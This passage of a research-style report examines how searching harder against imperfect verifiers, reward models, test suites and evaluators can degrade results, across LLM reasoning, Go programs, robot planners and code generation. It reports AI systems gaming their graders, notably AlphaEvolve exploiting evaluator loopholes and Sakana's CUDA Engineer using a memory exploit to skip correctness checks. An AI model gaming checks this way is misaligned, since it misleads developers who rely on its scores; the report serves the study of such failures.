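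The scores may still have been informative. The test measures only whether at least one valid candidate survives, which rewards variety, and the top eight candidates may be variations on the same overrated idea. The verifier also did better on finished solutions. Completing each candidate once and ranking it by the verifier's score for the completed version kept a valid candidate 1.7 to 6 percentage points more often.

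Yu and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter verifiers and noted that larger ones trained on more data might lose fewer valid paths. Their process reward model was trained on public data that was noisy and lacked some labels, which may be why it did worse.

### Three ways a guided search can fail

A failed search does not always mean that something fooled the verifier. The table separates three failures that a drop in accuracy can conceal.

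| Failure | What happens | Does it resemble fooling the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost path | The search drops every beginning that could have led to the right answer | No |
| Plausible error | A wrong solution that looks sound outscores a correct one | Yes |
| Degenerate text | Repetitive, empty or meaningless steps receive high scores | Yes |

A search can lose the correct path because the verifier scores a sound step too low, whereas Turner's warning concerns scores that are too high. But a beam has a fixed number of places, so an overrated rival can also push out a sound step. Yu and colleagues did not separate these two causes, so their figure of 77% to 89% shows how often the verifier failed to keep a valid path, but not how often it scored a bad step too high.

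Beam search can lose the correct path even when no verifier scores the steps. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a search that ranks partial answers by their probability under the language model and uses a reward model only at the end. The search estimates these probabilities by sampling, so a rare word that happens to be sampled looks more probable than it is and can displace the correct one.

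He and colleagues construct a case in which the right word has a probability of 1 in C at each step, and a search that draws up to C²/16 samples per step loses the correct answer at least half the time. With C = 50, that is 156 samples. The case is deliberately unfavourable and needs an enormous vocabulary, but it shows that early pruning is risky in itself.

### Wrong solutions that look right

Plausible errors arise without any effort to deceive. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, a 175-billion-parameter verifier scored as correct a solution that subtracted 400 from the price of a diamond jewel instead of a gold one. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large proposer, and suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse clues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

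Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada tested how often wrong answers win as best-of-n draws more samples. They used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, covering mathematics, formal proof and programming, and scored the responses with six reward models. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the wider spread. This combination should eventually make best-of-n fail as n grows.

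Overall accuracy still rose, from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series. Accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems that the researchers classed as showing reward hacking, meaning that harder selection on the score eventually made the answers worse. They seem to have formed this group by looking for such a decline, so the fall within it is unsurprising, but a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed it.

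A wide spread in the scores of wrong answers can also be harmless. On GSM8K solutions written by a Llama 3 model, the same reward model gave correct answers an average score of 6.4 with a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers an average of 2.5 with a variance of 7.5. The turning-point formula for normal distributions puts the crossover at about 125 samples. But both sets of scores had longer tails on the low side, so much of the extra spread among wrong answers came from very low scores. Best-of-n never selects those, so the real crossover probably takes more samples.

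### Filler that scores well

Snell and colleagues published several odd solutions that their beam search produced. One problem gives exchange rates between "daps", "yaps" and "baps" and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. The solution correctly reaches 40, then repeatedly adds lines such as "And we're done!", with scores of about 0.9. Another solution correctly finds that x = 1600, then restates this several times, with scores above 0.9. The researchers also saw very short solutions of only one or two steps.

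The repeated endings are weak evidence that the search exploited an error in the verifier. The verifier was trained to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and these solutions did, so a score of 0.9 was accurate. The extra lines wasted computation but didn't make the answers wrong.

The search can also keep poor text that the verifier scores poorly. In a problem about a geometric series, it kept the remark that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. The remark is irrelevant and false, since 255/512 = 0.498046875. The verifier scored it at 0.10, but the earlier steps had scored about as badly, and a beam search keeps its highest-scoring candidates even when all the scores are low.

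Filler steps do more harm before the problem is solved. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a step that restates the problem is correct, so a process reward model can score it highly even though it makes no progress. If a search multiplies the step scores, five real steps at 0.90 give a total of 0.59, while five restatements at 0.99 give 0.95. The search can therefore favor restatements even when every score is accurate, because the scores measure whether each step is correct and the search uses them to measure progress.

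### Newer verifiers on unfamiliar subjects

Fadeeva and colleagues tested a newer process reward model from the Qwen2.5-Math family. It had 7 billion parameters, while the model that wrote the solutions had 1.5 billion. The reward model's step-level training data came from MATH problems, so the researchers treated MATH as in-domain. They also tested it on harder mathematics (OlympiadBench), multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, and logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves). The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

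| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | Science | Common sense | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided solution | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Beam search, highest score wins | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search, majority vote | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 |

Beam search beat a single unguided solution on both sets of mathematics problems. It did worse than no search on the other three sets, although it kept five solutions in parallel and generated five candidates for each at every step.

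The bottom row uses the same kind of search, but the finished solutions vote on the answer instead of the verifier picking the one with the highest score. On the science questions, that change alone raised accuracy from 44.8% to 62.1%. In many cases, then, the search had kept the right answer to the end, but the verifier had scored a wrong one higher. These failures can come from plausible errors or high-scoring filler, but not from the search dropping correct paths.

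Using a verifier that predicts the final result avoided much of the damage. Beam search with this verifier averaged 58.7% across the five sets and generated about 12,300 tokens (words or word fragments) per problem, compared with 46.0% and 19,800 tokens with the verifier that scored each step. The difference in length fits the idea that scoring steps only for correctness encourages filler.

The researchers also increased the number of parallel solutions and the number of candidates together, from 1 to 8, on 100 problems from each of three sets. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH. With the step-by-step judge, accuracy started to fall at about 5 on OlympiadBench and at about 3 on the science questions. Overoptimization still occurred with the better verifier, but it did not appear on familiar problems within the range tested.

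*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* gives a formula for the maximum useful beam width. This limit grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the average lead of correct paths over incorrect ones and σ is the noise in the scores. Doubling Δ/σ therefore raises the limit to its fourth power, for example from 3 to 81. The paper tests the formula with three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions. When the search ranked paths by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the language model, widening the beam brought no benefit. With a process reward model, the search could use much wider beams.

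Gains can be very large when the search method suits the model and the verifier. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search outperformed a 405-billion-parameter model on the 500 MATH problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods on eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. No method was always best, but for each type of model, the best method's results improved steadily as the computing budget grew. This is compatible with beam search getting worse at large budgets, because a developer who chooses the best method at each budget will stop using beam search when another method overtakes it.

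## Planning game moves and robot actions against a score

Turner's warning concerns agents that carry out the plans they choose. Board-game programs and robots that pick their next movement by score do this on a small scale. In Go, chess and Hex, more search has generally produced stronger play, even though a neural network scores the positions. In two sets of robot experiments from November 2026, harder search against an imperfect score sometimes made the robot do worse.

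### How AlphaZero uses its value network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The move probabilities serve as the proposer, and the value serves as the grader.

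Before each move, the program runs many simulations, or visits:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves, favouring those with a high average value, a high probability and few earlier visits.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined before, the network scores that position.
3. The program adds the score to the running average of every move on the line.

The search then usually plays the move with the most visits. Suppose the network overrates a capture because it misses the opponent's best reply. The high value leads the search to run more simulations of the capture. Those simulations try out replies, and the strong reply lowers the capture's average value, so further search can correct the network's error. Best-of-n doesn't test its answers further, so an overrated answer wins if it has the highest score.

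Search greatly increases playing strength. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, with and without search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds per move, had a rating of 5,185. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

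*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones measured trained programs against another program that plays perfectly on a 9 × 9 board. The trained programs improved steadily and substantially as their search grew from 1 position to 512, and ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search.

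Training also corrects the network. After each game of self-play, the program adjusts the network's value for every position toward the actual result, which the rules determine, and its move probabilities toward the moves the search preferred. If the network overrates some kind of position, the program tends to steer into it and lose, and those losses lower the value. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million such games in its first three days of training.

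More search can still make play worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, invented a family of games in which every position is either won or lost. In the harshest version, every wrong move by the winning side loses the game. They proved that in this version, a search that explores widely enough chooses worse moves as it grows, even with perfect scores. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is almost the same below a good move as below a bad one, so averaging over a deep tree hides the difference between the moves.

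For a search of 1,000 positions, the proof requires an exploration setting of about 8,500, whereas ordinary settings are around 1. The effect also appeared in the paper's experiments under less extreme conditions. Earlier researchers had found it uncommon in real games, where neighbouring positions tend to have similar values.

### The opponents that beat KataGo

Self-play corrects only the errors that come up in self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for other errors in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an opponent, or adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but had no access to the weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

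The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo lost all 1,000 games it played without search. With 4,096 visits per move, more than enough to surpass the best human players, it lost 97.3%. It lost 82% with one million visits and 72% with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 82% and 72% figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but KataGo's loss rate clearly fell as search increased.

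More search therefore protected KataGo to some extent. It lost because a second agent steered the game into positions that KataGo's network misjudged, which Manheim and Garrabrant would class as an adversarial effect. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in about three years of public use. The second agent was optimized against KataGo specifically, and it found an error that ordinary play had missed. This is much what Turner predicted, although the agent was trying to win games, not to get a high score from KataGo.

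In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games against the new versions. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against a version from May 2023 with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, the researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network type caused its vulnerability. The table shows how often adversaries trained against each program beat it with ring attacks.

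| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

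The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Blocking a known attack also took few resources. But the defence did not work against slightly different rings, which human players handle just as easily. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the researchers suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never need to learn to judge a ring.

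### A robot planner with a learned reward model

To get a robot to open a drawer without a rule for scoring each movement, engineers can train a reward model on comparisons of recorded movements and have the robot search for plans that score well. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how this search affects the true return, the reward that the task's designers defined.

Their planner uses a common method called model predictive path integral control. A policy trained to imitate earlier behaviour suggests a plan 20 steps long, and the planner makes 256 noisy copies of it. The reward model scores every copy. The robot then carries out the first step of a weighted average of the copies and plans again from its new position. A plan with score J gets a weight proportional to

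e^(J/λ)

The setting λ controls how hard the planner searches. A lead of 0.05 points multiplies a plan's weight by 1.02 in gentle search (λ = 3) and by 148 in hard search (λ = 0.01), so hard search comes close to best-of-256. All the robots were simulated, and in the main tests the planner predicted movements with the simulator itself, so inaccurate movement predictions could not explain a failure.

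The tasks included two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a robot arm that opened a drawer or slid a plate. For each walker, the reward model learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, which matched the true ranking 73% of the time for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm, the researchers used computer-generated comparisons that were right 86% to 88% of the time, and also labelled several hundred pairs of clips themselves without seeing the true returns. The table gives average true returns over 10 or 20 runs.

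| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 computer labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 computer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

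Hard search with a learned reward model did worse than the imitation policy in every column. With the true reward, it did better everywhere except on Hopper, where the walker often fell over in a way that a 20-step plan was too short to predict. Part of the loss on Hopper therefore comes from the planner, not the reward model.

Search did help on another arm task, opening a window, with every amount of training data. With 2,000 computer labels, hard search also beat the imitation policy on the drawer task, scoring 948 against 898, but its score on the plate task still fell to 319.

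True return followed the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to language models. For the walkers, it rose at first and then fell. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, it fell from the start. On the drawer task, the initial effect of search changed from harmful to helpful at about 1,200 labels.

### Why accurate reward models still failed

The 300 human drawer labels gave the worst result in the table, even though they agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the labeller could decide. The reward model trained on them also had the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, 97%. Under hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In one recorded run, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle.

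Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to 55 pairs that the labeller had marked "can't tell". When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The result was the same when they dropped 55 pairs at random, but the drawer never opened when they dropped the 55 "can't tell" pairs, so the failure did not come from having fewer labels. The planner chooses among small variations on one plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hardest to make.

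The drawer models' accuracy on held-out pairs did not show how poorly they would guide the planner. The model trained on 500 computer labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return. Another model, which scored camera images instead of the simulator's exact state, ranked 87% of held-out pairs correctly. Hard search with the image model opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for the state-based model.

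The researchers also tested best-of-n, using noisy copies of the imitation policy's action as candidates. A single noisy action got a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With a verifier trained on 500 pairs, selection did worse than a single noisy action on both tasks from n = 16, with returns of 530 and 375. With a verifier trained on 2,000 pairs, it did better at every n they tried. Even a perfect verifier only brought the return back up to that of the original action without noise.

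A bound that they prove shows why a planner that knows only the typical size of the errors can guarantee so little. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the N proposals. If the planner takes the single top-scoring plan, its true gain can fall short of the predicted gain by as much as

σ · √(N − 1)

The shortfall is that large when the errors fall almost entirely on the winning plan. With normally distributed scores, the predicted gain grows only about as fast as √(2 log N). If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and σ is 0.5, the top plan out of 4 has a predicted gain of about 1.0 and a worst-case shortfall of 0.9, so a small gain is guaranteed. With 256 plans, the predicted gain is 2.8 and the worst-case shortfall is 8.0. Real errors will rarely be so concentrated, so the bound limits what a planner can guarantee but does not predict its usual performance.

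### Best-of-n with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator as the verifier and added errors of known size. The robot policy, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It samples up to 75 short action sequences, and the verifier simulates each for five control steps. Half of the score is for progress on the task and half is for safety, such as not touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand. The robot carries out the top-scoring sequence, and the policy then samples again.

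The tests covered 60 cases (20 tasks at three levels of difficulty), with ten runs for each setting. One type of error added random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The errors affected only the scoring, and the robot's movements followed the accurate simulator.

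Across all 60 cases and the three types of error, selection still helped a little. The share of runs that finished the task safely rose from 43.8% with no selection to 47.0% with 75 candidates, compared with 49.8% for an error-free verifier. Safety violations fell from 10.3% of runs to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the error-free verifier. The errors eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the possible reduction in violations.

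Results on some groups of tasks got worse with more candidates. On the hardest tasks near simulated people, with an arm model that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When a robot had to hand over a soda can and the verifier had noisy object positions, safe completion fell from five runs in ten at 5 candidates to one in ten at 75.

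Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so they show that reversals can happen but not how often. When the researchers increased the number of runs per case to 18, safe completion near simulated people still fell, from 77% to 64%, but a similar reversal on obstacle-avoidance tasks weakened.

### Why a safety check misses more as n grows

An unsafe action can get the highest score in two ways. The verifier may predict the violation but give the action enough credit for progress to outweigh it, or it may wrongly predict that the action is safe. Designers can prevent the first by rejecting every action the verifier predicts is unsafe, but that rule cannot prevent the second.

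Suppose the robot has to reach past a person's hand, and the verifier places the hand 10 cm from its real position. The verifier then rates a path through the real hand as clear, and that path may also be the most direct. Perhaps none of five candidates would take it, but one of 75 probably would, and that candidate would score higher on progress than the slower, safer routes. The safety check removes the unsafe actions that the verifier detects, so any that remain are ones it has wrongly rated as safe.

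Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from 40 cases with noisy object positions and applied a rule that allowed only actions the verifier rated safe. The number of decisions in which the rule led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With 5 candidates, the verifier rated no action safe in another 268 decisions, which the researchers left out of the count. Some of the increase may come from these decisions, because having more candidates gave the verifier more chances to approve an unsafe one.

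Under the other two errors, the robot carried out more unsafe actions that the verifier had judged safe. The count rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

The researchers then had the system pick among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. At the best settings, safe completion with 75 candidates rose from 48.7% to 53.0% for the weak arm model and from 47.8% to 52.2% for the strong one. With noisy object positions, it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%, and no single setting was best for all three errors.

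The two larger results are above the 49.8% reached by always taking the error-free verifier's top-scoring option. That verifier looks only five steps ahead, so its top-scoring option may not always be the best one for finishing a whole task. Softening may have helped with this short horizon as well as with the simulator's errors.

They also tried changing the weights on safety and progress in the score. On the tasks near simulated people, the new weights and softened selection together gave 86% safe completion at 75 candidates. Across the wider set of tasks, the new weights worsened results for the weak arm model and barely changed safe completion for the strong one. With noisy object positions, the fitting procedure gave the safety score no weight, and violations rose slightly.

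### When errors come to light

A game program can often find an error before it acts, because a larger search looks further ahead from the moves that seem best and can reach positions where the error is obvious. The robot planners used a larger search to score more alternatives, not to look further ahead in any of them. In one recorded drawer run, the arm moved to an empty corner that the reward model overrated. The planner had predicted the movement correctly but had only the reward model to judge whether the arm should be there.

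Game programs also learn from the results of the moves they choose, but the robots' plans were scored the same way however many times the drawer failed to open. To supply some of this feedback, Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 comparisons, let the planner search against it, and then collected 250 more comparisons from the planner's movements. Hard search then earned 834 on the drawer, compared with 504 when all 500 comparisons came from the original data. When they used five reward models and lowered a plan's score where the models disagreed, the return reached 975, above the imitation policy's 898.

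They also tested a rule that checks the reward model before relying on it. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's proposals, and the planner searches less if the reward model's rankings often differ from these. When the person's rankings were correct, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. It kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return, so the rule was safer than hard search but no better than not searching.

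The result depended on who ranked the 100 pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model ranked them, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the planner hardly searched and opened the drawer in every run.

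## Search against tests, proof checkers and automatic evaluators

The robot planners searched against a learned reward model or a faulty simulator. A computer can grade programs and formal proofs without any learned judgement, by running a program on test inputs or checking every inference in a proof.

Many of these graders only accept or reject. The system keeps sampling until a candidate passes, then returns it. A reward model can rank one bad answer above every good one, but a wrong program that passes a set of tests only ties with the correct programs that pass.

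### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose a model's attempts at one problem are independent, and each is correct with probability r. The tests accept a correct attempt with probability c and a wrong one with probability f, the false-positive rate. A single attempt then passes with probability cr + f(1 − r), and the chance that a passing attempt is correct is

P(correct | accepted) = cr / (cr + f(1 − r))

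This formula does not include the number of attempts, so an answer that passes on the thousandth try is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. More tries make it more likely that some answer passes, so the chance of returning a correct answer rises toward, but never above, this value, which is 100% only if f is zero.

For example, suppose r is 13% and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, about 35 pass, of which 13 are correct, so the ceiling is about 37%. The chance of returning a correct program is 13% with one try, 27% with three and 37% with ten. Further tries add almost nothing, but if the tests accepted only 2.5% of wrong programs, the ceiling would rise to 86%.

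On a single problem, the true score therefore levels off instead of falling as it does in the rare-exploit example. But the chance of returning a wrong program rises from 22% with one try to 63% with unlimited tries. A system that stops after a few tries returns nothing in many of those cases, which may be better than returning a program with a hidden bug.

### Short test suites checked against longer ones

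The figures in that example come from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated them for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the harder problems in HumanEval. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python exercises, each with a few tests. Other researchers had already written much longer test suites for both. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the grader and the longer suites to determine whether solutions were actually correct.

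Each model produced at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval exercise and 50 to each MBPP exercise. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed a longer set of tests more often. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Even with unlimited resampling, some of the weaker models would be less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their solutions that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

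The researchers speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. But the formula already predicts some of the difference, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs that could pass the tests, even if each one is no harder to catch. If the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs regardless of which model wrote them, a passing program is correct 96% of the time when r is 87% and only 37% of the time when r is 13%.

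The false positives they examined were ordinary bugs. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Another program was supposed to sort number words but dropped any that appeared twice. False positives also tended to be less readable than correct programs and to break more of the prompt's rules on naming, commenting and length.

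The longer tests are sometimes wrong too. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP exercises because the longer tests rejected every solution that had passed the originals, whichever model wrote it, which suggested that the tests were faulty. Some exercises are also ambiguous about unusual inputs, such as an empty list. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an inspection of MBPP solutions that passed the original tests but failed the longer ones, which found that only about half were really wrong. The measured false-positive rates may therefore be too high, especially for MBPP. Stroebl and colleagues expected ambiguity to affect strong and weak models equally, which would not change the comparison between them, but they did not test this.

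### How many attempts to allow

A developer who loses nothing by returning a wrong program should keep sampling until one passes the tests. Stroebl and colleagues studied the case where a wrong program does harm. They gave each correct program a value of 1, an empty result a value of 0, and each false positive a penalty between 0 and 8. For each exercise, they then shuffled 200 saved samples 1,000 times to find the average value for each limit on the number of attempts.

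Their simplified model shows why the best limit is low. For Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of the exercises as easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table gives the model's results.

| Maximum attempts | Correct program | Wrong program | Nothing passes | Value if an error costs 1 | Value if an error costs 4 |
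|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | −0.41 |

The first attempt produces a passing program for most of the easy exercises. Later attempts are mainly on hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. Each attempt from the third on adds more wrong programs than correct ones.

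The real samples gave similar results. When the penalty for an error was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts. When the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family. The researchers could not explain why false positives increased so much more slowly for these models than for Llama 3.1 70B.

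The value declines because the mix of unsolved exercises changes, not because the search finds increasingly strange errors. The false-positive rate on any one exercise stays the same. A developer could avoid much of the harm by stopping early on hard exercises, if the system could recognize them.

### Unreliable tests in larger software tasks

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt passed the project's tests for 56% of the bugs. The best system then available scored 43% with a single attempt.

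They also found that 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same program. Some of these tests occasionally rejected the official fix. In two problems, the outcome depended on the order of items in a Python set, so a program that did not sort them would pass on some runs and fail on others.

Repeated sampling gives flaky tests many chances to pass a wrong program. If a wrong program passes a flaky test on one run in 50, 250 such programs have a 99% chance of producing at least one pass. Brown and colleagues repeated their analysis without the flaky problems and got similar results, so flakiness does not explain the overall gain from repeated sampling.

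The opposite error turned up in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Of 122 problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests contain inputs that violate the problem statement, such as a zero where the number should be positive. On these problems, a correct program passes only if it also happens to produce the output that the tests accept. If the rejected programs are otherwise as good as those that pass, this error wastes attempts without making the answers worse.

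Another weakness of the 56% figure is that the same tests were used to choose the programs and to measure the success rate, so any wrong fix that passed counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the false positives they found if they had used the original tests for both purposes. Tests of this kind can pass wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of bugs, in which an automated attacker searched for incorrect fixes that would pass. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled problems in one attempt and on 28.5% after repeated attempts. An ordinary proposer, which isn't searching for such fixes, would presumably find fewer.

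### How AlphaEvolve found gaps in its evaluators

Some systems search against a numerical score and start each round from the best earlier results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to modify the highest-scoring ones. An evaluator, usually a short program written by the user, runs and scores each new version.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. The researchers often had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good object instead of describing one directly. Each search program had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, in which it could try millions of objects.

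A numerical search inside an evolved program adds a great deal of selection to each call to the language model. In best-of-n, the language model gives protection because the grader scores only answers that the model would plausibly write. The numerical search weakens this protection because it can reach objects that no language model would suggest.

The researchers observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. This could happen when an evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points but the condition had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at every one of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it would pass the check despite badly violating the condition. In setups that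 relied on cheap language models, the search could also exploit their unreliable answers.

A finer grid shrinks this loophole but does not close it. A sound check must also cover the gaps between points, for example by limiting how steeply the function can change. If the points are 0.1 apart and the slope is at most 2, a function that is at least 0.1 at every checked point cannot fall below zero between them, because no location is more than 0.05 from a checked point. Georgiev and colleagues also found that some scores drew the search toward trivial solutions, and concluded that designing the evaluator was critical to finding anything new.

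Their best results had support from outside the evaluator. One problem was to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite space with p points along each axis. The evaluator averaged results over many large values of p to discourage constructions that worked only for particular cases. AlphaEvolve found new constructions in three dimensions. A second system, Deep Think, derived formulas for their sizes, which the researchers compared with sizes they computed for several values of p. In one case, AlphaProof then turned the argument into a proof that Lean could check. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

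Even a perfect evaluator shows only that a particular object has the required property. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to three further problems and leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interpret the resulting constructions as conjectures or proof outlines, and supply the arguments that turn them into theorems.

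### Programs that beat the timer

Searching for fast programs is riskier than searching for programs that only have to pass tests. A faster measured time always ranks higher, so a program that causes a false timing can outrank every program that is timed correctly.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, the small programs that perform calculations on graphics chips. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Outside analysts could not reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

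Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a revised account in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of GPU problems, and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times.

That fall does not show how much of the speedup came from incorrect programs. The researchers excluded more than 80 tasks, most of them because a language model judged the reference program to be inefficient. In one, the reference program multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, without skipping the zeros. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that takes a billion multiplications, while scaling each row by its diagonal entry takes a million. The system found this shortcut, and its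 kernel ran 51 times as fast. The kernel's method is mathematically sound, and the speedup mainly reflects the inefficient reference program.

Another kernel ran about 124 times as fast by skipping nearly the whole task. One of the later steps was a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. Here the list had only one entry, so the result was always 1 whatever the earlier steps produced, and the kernel used 1 directly. Its output was right for the task as written, but the kernel would be useless in a real network, where the list would have more entries.

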